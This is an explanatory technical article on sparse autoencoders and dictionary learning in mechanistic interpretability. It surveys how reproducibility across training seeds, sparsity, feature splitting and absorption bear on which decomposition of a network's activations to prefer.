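# Criteria for preferring one dictionary decomposition of a neural network's activations

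## Dictionaries, activations and why many decompositions fit

A dictionary decomposition rewrites a neural network's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use these decompositions to break a network's state into parts small enough to name and test. However, many dictionaries fit the same internal states about equally well, and separate training runs produce different ones, so a good fit is not enough to decide which to use. Researchers have proposed other reasons to prefer a dictionary: a second training run returns the same one, it is sparse, it gives a short description of the data, it reconstructs the internal states faithfully, it preserves the network's output, it matches the network's own computation, people can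 interpret it, or other networks yield the same one.

### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. An activation is the network's vector at one layer for one input. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation at each layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still often use, d is 768.

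The obvious way to take such a vector apart is to read it one number at a time. If a nonlinear function has just acted on each number separately, the numbers are the layer's neurons; *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word for this case. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image models come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. There, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

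Elsewhere in a network, the individual numbers have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors that represent words. If you multiply all of them by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights applied to them by M⁻¹, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate has changed. Much the same holds for the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reads from and adds to. Researchers train many dictionaries on the residual stream, where they have to look for directions because the axes have no particular meaning.

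### Superposition

A feature here is a property that the network itself represents or uses. The working assumption behind dictionaries is that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activation has to be a linear function of the feature values.

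A d-dimensional space holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere with each other, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The interference can stay low if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

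Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and when present, one adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. A positive activation then means the first feature is present, and a negative one means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each is present independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand when p = 0.01. Features can also cancel in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can carry three features without error as long as only one is active at a time, but when all three are equally active their sum is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

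Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues show that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features without any superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and add that dictionary methods can return interpretable results even without it. Superposition is the main reason for wanting more directions than the d dimensions of the activation space. Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most d directions, which would be enough if networks stored at most d features.

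### The sparse autoencoder

The task, then, is to find a set of directions and, for each activation, a short list of weights on them. Classical sparse coding solves for the weights afresh for every data point, which is too slow for the volume of activations that a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to produce the weights in one pass. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

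z = ReLU(E(x − m) + b)

x̂ = Dz + m

Here x is the activation. The encoder subtracts a learned offset m, multiplies by a matrix E that has one row for each learned unit, and adds a bias b. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the code z, a list of n numbers, most of which should be zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each number in z by the matching column, sums the results and adds m back to get the rebuilt activation x̂.

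Each unit, with its direction and its rule for being active, is called a latent. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often prefer this word to "feature", which has come to mean several different things. The distinction also matters here because the question is whether a latent matches a feature.

Training adjusts E, D, m and b to make the following loss small, on average over a large set of activations:

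‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its strength λ. Ideally, one would penalise the number of active latents. But that number does not change when a weight changes slightly, so gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot use it to adjust the weights. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' values instead.

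The substitute pulls all values towards zero, including those of latents that ought to be fully active. It also lets the SAE lower the penalty without changing the output, by making every value in the code smaller and every column of D longer. Designers usually prevent this by fixing each column's length at one.

Gao and colleagues use a more direct rule called TopK. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher chooses k instead of λ.

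Three numbers describe the result. Dictionary size, n, is the number of latents. Researchers choose n, and Shi and colleagues distinguish it from the unknown number of features in the network. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Researchers usually report reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

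### One vector, several decompositions

Even in two dimensions, a vector can have many exact decompositions. With the unit vectors u = (1,0), v = (0,1) and w = (1,1)/√2, the vector (1,1) equals both u + v and √2·w. Infinitely many mixtures of these two are also exact, since (1 − t)u + (1 − t)v + t√2·w = (1,1) for every t between 0 and 1.

The sparsity penalty favors √2·w over u + v, whether it counts active latents or sums their values. The sum u + v has two active latents whose values add up to 2, while √2·w has one active latent with a value of about 1.41. This does not establish whether the network, in the state (1,1), represents two features at once or a single distinct feature.

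Now suppose that a layer produces only three activations, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), equally often. A dictionary containing just u and v reconstructs all of them exactly, with an average L0 of 4/3. Adding w keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers the average L0 to 1, but makes the dictionary larger. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to choose between the two dictionaries.

### Harmless and substantive freedom

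Some differences between dictionaries should not affect how we interpret the network. The latents can be listed in any order. A latent with direction (1,0) and value 3 makes the same contribution as one with direction (2,0) and value 1.5. If the code may contain negative numbers, flipping the signs of both a direction and its value also leaves the contribution unchanged.

Theorists set this freedom aside when they ask whether a dictionary is identifiable. Barez and colleagues suppose that a true dictionary and a sparse code generated the activations, perhaps with noise. They call an SAE identifiable if training recovers both, apart from reordering and rescaling. This definition assumes that a true dictionary exists, which may not be the case for a trained network.

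Even after allowing for reordering and rescaling, two dictionaries can differ in their directions. The vector (2,1) is 2u + v, and it is also u + √2·w. A dictionary of u and v and a dictionary of u and w are the same size, and both reconstruct this vector exactly with two active latents. Counting active latents therefore doesn't distinguish them, although the sum of the latent values does, since it is 3 for the first and about 2.41 for the second. More generally, for any invertible matrix R, the product Dz equals (DR)(R⁻¹z), so replacing the dictionary D with DR and the codes z with R⁻¹z leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The new codes will normally have many more nonzero entries, so requiring sparsity rules out most of these replacements, but not all of them.

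Dictionary size is also a free choice. With enough latents, an SAE can give each activation in the data its own latent. Sharkey and colleagues observe that ever larger and sparser dictionaries end up this way, and that the result is plainly less interpretable. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active at a time (k = 1), which can reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure at all. Such a dictionary would rank first in any comparison that used only reconstruction error and the number of active latents (L0).

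Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have many codes. When n directions span a space of d dimensions and n is larger than d, the codes that reproduce an activation exactly form a family with n − d free dimensions. For 32,768 latents and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 32,000 free dimensions if the codes aren't required to be sparse or non-negative. An SAE returns one code for each activation, but its encoder selects that code, and a different encoder with the same dictionary could select another. According to Barez and colleagues, several distinct sparse codes can produce the same activation when the directions overlap heavily, and they expect heavy overlap to be hard to avoid in large language models.

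Sparse codes are much easier to find when the dictionary is known, and if its directions are suitable, some methods provably recover a sparse code from an activation. Interpretability researchers have only the activations, so they must estimate the directions and codes together. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately, and stress that accurate reconstruction does not show that the directions are the right ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine had a similar concern about translation, where rival manuals could fit everything a speaker says.

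### Three questions for every criterion

**Does the criterion pick out one dictionary?** It does not if it leaves ties between dictionaries that differ in more than harmless ways, such as the tie over (2,1). Near-ties count too, because training may produce any of several dictionaries with almost the same score. A criterion that only narrows the choice can still be useful, but it cannot support the claim that a given latent is the network's own unit.

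**Does it track what the network does?** Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionary learning decomposes the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Structure in the statistics of the activations (features of the activations) may not be structure that later computation uses (features of the model). For example, suppose the layer after the one with three activations uses only the first coordinate. Then (1,0) and (1,1) have the same effect on the rest of the network, and v describes variation that nothing uses. Suppose instead that the next layer contains a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). On these data it fires only for (1,1), so the network uses the combination, and there is much more reason to include w in the dictionary. The activations are identical in the two cases, so no criterion based only on them could give the right answer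 in both.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size, the value of λ or k, the layer, and the data on which the SAE trains. Sharkey and colleagues count the dependence on training data as a defect in a method that researchers had hoped would find a network's fundamental units. A criterion may favour a single dictionary at each setting but a different one when the setting changes, in which case the result depends partly on the researcher's choice. For example, a dictionary of u and v needs w to rebuild (1,1) when k = 1, but not when k = 2.

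## Two training runs on one model give different dictionaries

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. Researchers have reasons for choosing a dictionary size or a value of k, but not for preferring one seed to another. If a latent appears under one seed but not another, it may come from the starting weights rather than from the network being studied. The most direct check is reproducibility, which researchers can test by training a second SAE with a new seed and seeing which latents reappear.

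### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

Latents come in no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They ran the algorithm once on the dictionary directions and once on the rows of the encoder matrix, which help determine when each latent is active. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner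 both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and two vectors are unlikely to be that close by chance, because random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

By this count the two runs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share of unmatched latents falls as runs are added, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so more runs would probably still leave some latents unmatched.

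These figures depend heavily on the settings. Longer training raises the overlap, and larger dictionaries lower it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512 to 54.5% in one of 32,768. A larger k also lowers the overlap, sometimes sharply. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three values of k on a model whose activations have 512 dimensions. About 64% of latents recurred in all three runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most latents had almost stopped firing, but only about 16% of the rest recurred.

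Many latents that appear in only one run are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted which texts activate the latent. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many latents from a single run also scored well. One, which scored 0.865 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was matched with in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Their count doesn't show whether the second SAE missed the country names or spread them over other latents.

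### Removing the latents that do not return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, about 75% did. This is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionary is also smaller. About half the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training shrank the unstable group only up to a point, and it still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

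To test whether the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off N randomly chosen stable latents, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and measured how much of the variance the SAE still explained. They then did the same with 4N unstable latents. The larger number more than makes up for unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), since it removes about 1.6 times as many firings on average. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially.

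SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so this result may partly mean that every run finds the directions that help reconstruction most. A second measurement is better evidence because the SAEs were not trained on it. Gerasimov and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing the stable latents again did far more damage than removing the unstable ones.

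The unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Their individual directions change with the seed, but the region they occupy, called a subspace, stays roughly the same. Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable directions from one run and found the smaller set of dimensions that captures most of their variation. Those dimensions also closely fit the unstable directions from another run.

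Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using synthetic data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 under nearly every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The pattern is less clear in GPT-2, where unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, against 80% for stable ones, so the region the unstable latents share is large. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown one possible cause of instability and that others may contribute.

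### One circle, many dictionaries

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such regions in language models. Some concepts vary continuously, and their activations lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. Moving an activation from the Wednesday position towards the Thursday position changes the model's output smoothly, so the shape matters to later computation.

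Activations spread evenly around a circle show why a loop causes trouble. Latent values can't be negative, so two directions can reconstruct only the points in the wedge between them, and covering the whole circle takes at least three. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point is an exact weighted sum of the two directions on either side of it. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another exact dictionary, and because the points are evenly spread, it has the same average L0 and the same average sum of latent values. The same is true of any other rotation, so infinitely many dictionaries tie exactly on reconstruction and sparsity. But after the 60-degree rotation, each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no directions under the 0.7 rule.

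The rule can also err the other way, by counting different directions as shared. Suppose the dictionary has twelve directions on the circle, 30 degrees apart. However you rotate them, each stays within 15 degrees of an old one, so the rule counts all twelve as shared even though they now cover different stretches of the circle. This error might explain another finding by Lim and colleagues, that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary recur more often than isolated ones, since a latent in a crowded region may match just because some direction is nearby in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues checked by comparing when the latents fire. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest candidates showed almost no correlation, so most of the matches look real.

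SAEs trained on Llama divide up these shapes. For the years, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that respond to the final digit and others that carry information about the decade. Covering a shape well took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. They infer from the geometry that different seeds divide the same shape differently. This is consistent with the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2, although it isn't obvious that fragments of spelling would lie on a smooth curve.

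### Blocks instead of directions

If the network uses a whole plane and the axes within it are arbitrary, a dictionary could list planes instead of directions. A block-sparse featurizer does this with blocks, which are small sets of perpendicular directions. For each activation, it keeps the k blocks that contribute most and sets the rest to zero. Rotating the directions within a block changes neither the size of its contribution nor the reconstruction, so the rotation is as harmless as reordering the dictionary's entries.

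Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried this in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using synthetic data with 128 known features, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes. Single blocks captured 77% of the variation in their features on average. An ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters captured 36%, and grouping its latents by when they fire raised this to as much as 65%.

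They then trained ten block dictionaries that differed only in the seed. Segments, spheres, helices and tori were each recovered in a single block almost every time. Other shapes were recovered whole under some seeds but not others, usually because two blocks had each captured a perpendicular part. Every feature was recovered in a single block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks did not stop the splitting. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete until only one represents the feature, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

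Blocks therefore remove the arbitrary choice of axes, but how a feature divides between blocks is still partly arbitrary. Using blocks also means choosing their size. Jerpelea and Ananthram knew how many features were active at once and how many dimensions the largest one needed, but nobody knows either for a real network. When they trained a dictionary with a mixture of block sizes, features ended up in blocks of the wrong size.

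### The case for requiring agreement

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs and design SAEs to increase it. Explaining thousands of latents takes a lot of work, which can be reused for a new SAE only if the same latents appear in it. Steering a model or deleting knowledge by editing a latent also assumes that the latent is well defined. If the basic units change from run to run, any explanation of a mechanism in terms of those units is hard to check. In reply to Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues argue that even a merely useful decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable.

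Song and colleagues also think the pessimism is premature. Theorems give conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits the data, and on Pythia 160M their TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired latents. This figure averages over all pairs, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% counts only those above a threshold, so the two are not comparable. The 0.80 is also a best case, because Song and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement was much higher for common latents (0.96 for the most frequent group) than for rare ones (0.51).

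TopK was among the most consistent designs in their comparison, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than SAEs trained with a penalty on the latent values. Gerasimov and colleagues also found TopK less consistent. At similar sparsity, 9.8% of latents were unstable with TopK and 0.3% with the penalty, though the TopK SAE explained 89% of the variance and the penalised one 83%. Differences in how many latents never fire may explain part of the conflict, which remains unresolved.

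The best evidence for the criterion is a control by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group collapsed, so high agreement depends on the activations and not only on SAE training.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The learned dictionaries contained close matches for the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77, because several different latents could closely match the same feature.

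### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

Runs can agree because they started close together. Archetypal SAEs, designed to improve stability, build each direction as a weighted average of typical activations, and every run starts from the same set. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave the runs different starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries (1 minus the cosine of the closest match) was about 0.35, against 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the shared start had produced the agreement. They want researchers to show that runs begin far apart and converge. Most of the studies above have a milder form of this problem because they feed every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues say that this probably makes their runs easier to match.

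Truly independent runs can also converge on the same wrong dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average and one that tended to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the fifth. In a larger example with a true L0 of 11, an SAE held to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that when L0 is too low, training does not settle on the correct dictionary, wherever it starts. The proof does not show that all runs end in the same place, but the correlations in the data determine which features get mixed, and every run trains on data with the same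 correlations.

Song and colleagues expect agreement between runs to fall again once k is too small, which would make the peak a useful guide for choosing k. The GPT-2 results from Gerasimov and colleagues show no such peak between k = 80 and k = 32, the smallest value they tried, and the stable share rose from 50% to 62% over that range.

Latents with matching directions can still behave differently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests what matched latents do in two image models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. Between 12% and 70% of pairs had nearly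 the same effect, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none did when Li shuffled the partners. To predict the result from directions alone, Li required a cosine of 0.96 between dictionary directions, far stricter than the usual 0.7.

Reproducibility also measures only how well runs of one method agree, so it cannot distinguish between methods that each return the same dictionary every time. Principal component analysis normally returns the same directions on every run, apart from their signs, so it would score higher than every SAE on this criterion, even though it can return at most d directions.

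Reproducibility works better as a way to choose latents within one method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal SAE. However, some of its latents drifted during that training towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that selecting strictly for reproducibility discards directions that help reconstruction.

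## Blue squares and Einstein: what sparsity selects

SAE training already rewards sparsity, so every SAE satisfies this criterion to some degree. The usual argument is that if each input contains only a few of the network's features, the right dictionary should need only a few active latents. However, a dictionary can also become sparser by merging features that the network represents separately.

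### Six latents or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Each object has one colour and one shape, and its activation is the sum of the two matching directions. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six, and two are active for every object. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, and only one is active. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so a sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even if colour and shape are independent.

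The merging can happen one latent at a time. If all nine objects are equally common, adding a "blue square" latent to the original six saves one active latent on one input in nine, which lowers the average L0 from 2 to about 1.89. Each further combination lowers it by another ninth, until L0 reaches 1 and the original six never fire. L0 has no penalty for extra latents, which is one reason some researchers count bits instead. How far the merging goes therefore depends on how many latents the researcher allows, regardless of whether later layers use colour and shape separately.

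Sparsity can also favour the separate features. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three active at once in each group. A dictionary of the 18 separate features has 3 + 3 = 6 active latents. A dictionary of all 81 pairs has 3 × 3 = 9, if a latent fires whenever both of its features are present. In general, when a features are active in one group and b in the other, the first dictionary has a + b active latents and the second has ab. The pair dictionary is sparser if a or b is 1, equally sparse if both are 2, and less sparse for any larger numbers.

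This reversal depends on how the encoder selects latents. If the active features are equally strong, their sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ equals (u₁ + v₁) + (u₂ + v₂) + (u₃ + v₃), so three of the 81 pairs are enough to reconstruct it. There are six such pairings, all equally sparse. An SAE would have trouble selecting one of them, because its encoder scores each latent separately and all nine pairs of an active u and an active v fit the activation equally well.

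The reversal also disappears if you add up the latents' values instead of counting them. With perpendicular directions of length one, and each feature at a value of 1, the separate code's values add up to 6. The pairs' values add up to 3√2, or about 4.24, whether three or nine pairs are active, so the standard SAE penalty would still favour the pairs.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents in real SAEs. They wanted to know whether a large enough SAE finds "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents and the same sparsity penalty.

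A method called stitching compares two sizes of SAE by inserting latents from the larger one into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE now counts it twice, so the inserted latent is called a reconstruction latent.

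There are too many combinations to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by direction. On GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Inserting latents one at a time supported this cutoff, since novel latents tended to lower the error and the others tended to raise it. They repeated the comparison on two SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The cutoff that worked there was 0.4, so it has to be tuned to each model.

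Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE was missing information. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, so differences between training runs would explain few of the novel latents.

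Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in rather than inserted. Leask and colleagues linked latents from the two SAEs wherever their similarity was above the cutoff, then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each linked group with the larger SAE's. These swaps almost always lowered L0. Their effect on the error is less clear. It improved on average according to the main results, but an appendix figure indicates that swaps generally made it worse. Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as you would expect if "blue" and "square" had merged.

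This merging doesn't show in the overall L0, which stays between 42 and 44 as the dictionary grows from 3,072 latents to 98,304, while the squared error falls from 1.89 to 1.14. In stitching, novel latents raise L0 and swaps lower it, so the two effects may roughly cancel.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large SAEs contain merged latents, it may be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary directions instead of on the network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from one of their GPT-2 SAEs.

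A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Other latents broke down more oddly, such as the one for the Android operating system, which combined meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To test whether the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from a list of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with their nearest counterparts from that SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Many latents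 in the large SAE are therefore, at least roughly, combinations of latents from a small one.

This doesn't show that the parts are more fundamental than the whole. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary itself, and a different size or sparsity could give different parts. Most importantly, it doesn't take into account how GPT-2 uses the directions. GPT-2 might use "German" and "scientist" separately, use the whole direction to recall facts about Einstein, or do both.

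Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Their tests give little guidance on how to choose. When they used single latents as classifiers on eight datasets, the best size varied across datasets.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses the same idea during training, by penalising an SAE for latents that a meta-SAE can decompose. With the average L0 fixed at 64, the penalised SAEs' latents fired together less often and were easier to explain than those of ordinary SAEs. Both kinds are equally sparse, so sparsity can't be the reason to prefer the penalised ones. The effect also grows with the strength of the new penalty, which the researcher also has to choose.

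### Splitting and absorption

Spelling is a convenient test of whether a latent covers a whole concept, because it is easy to check which tokens start with a given letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used this test on the Gemma Scope SAEs in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent from a smaller one. It happened more often in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

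However, Shi and colleagues point out that the training objective can favour a split even when the data contain no finer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with points on a circle, where SAEs slightly lowered their loss by using more latents, each firing less often.

On a circle of radius one, the latent values add up to 1.65 on average with three evenly spaced directions, 1.02 with twelve, and 1.01 with 24. Two latents are active at almost every point in all three cases, so L0 doesn't change. The penalty on the sum of values keeps falling as directions are added, although by less and less. The latents used to cover the circle more finely are not available for rarer features.

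Absorption is harder to notice. One Gemma Scope latent appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues say the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

They also prove that absorption can lower the sparsity penalty without affecting reconstruction. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The token "short" has both, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. Now let the "short" latent absorb a share δ of the first feature:

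(1 − δ)f₁ + 1·(f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The left-hand side is the "starts with S" latent with value 1 − δ, plus the "short" latent with value 1. The reconstruction is exact for any δ from 0 to 1, but the values sum to 2 − δ. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent has value 0 and only the "short" latent is active. If 5% of inputs have both features and another 20% have only the first, raising δ from 0 to 1 lowers the average sum of values from 0.30 to 0.25.

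Shi and colleagues caution that this proof covers only one family of dictionaries, so it does not show that the best dictionary overall absorbs. The proof also lets the absorbing direction grow longer, which most SAEs prevent, but the incentive remains when the length is fixed at one. The two values then add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in training. Their small SAE recovered all four features when the features were independent, but it absorbed when one feature occurred only alongside another.

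They then asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time to test which features it uses. Removing the "short" latent did far more damage than removing any other. Once they took out the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. Gemma therefore does use "starts with S" on this token, even though the latent that seems to represent it is inactive. This is strong evidence that sparsity can favour a code that doesn't match what the network does, because the sparser code here doesn't separately represent a feature that affects the output. However, the "starts with S" direction came from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, and may not match the network's own unit exactly.

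Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Shi and colleagues reported average rates of up to about 0.35, with more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rates are probably higher, since the measure counts a case only if the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to objectives that reward sparsity on each input separately. It adds a term that encourages an SAE to use the same latents consistently across inputs, and reports less of both with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

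### How many latents should be active?

Too low an L0 moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary, so making a dictionary sparser is not a safe default. The smallest example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows why. It has two perpendicular features and allows only one active latent. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. With one correct latent for each feature, the SAE reconstructs the first feature alone perfectly but misses one feature when both appear, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, in a ratio of three to two, lowers the error to about 0.15.

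Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, but each latent picks up a negative amount of the other feature. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but it leaves many latents correct and is easier to undo. On synthetic data with a true L0 of 11, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

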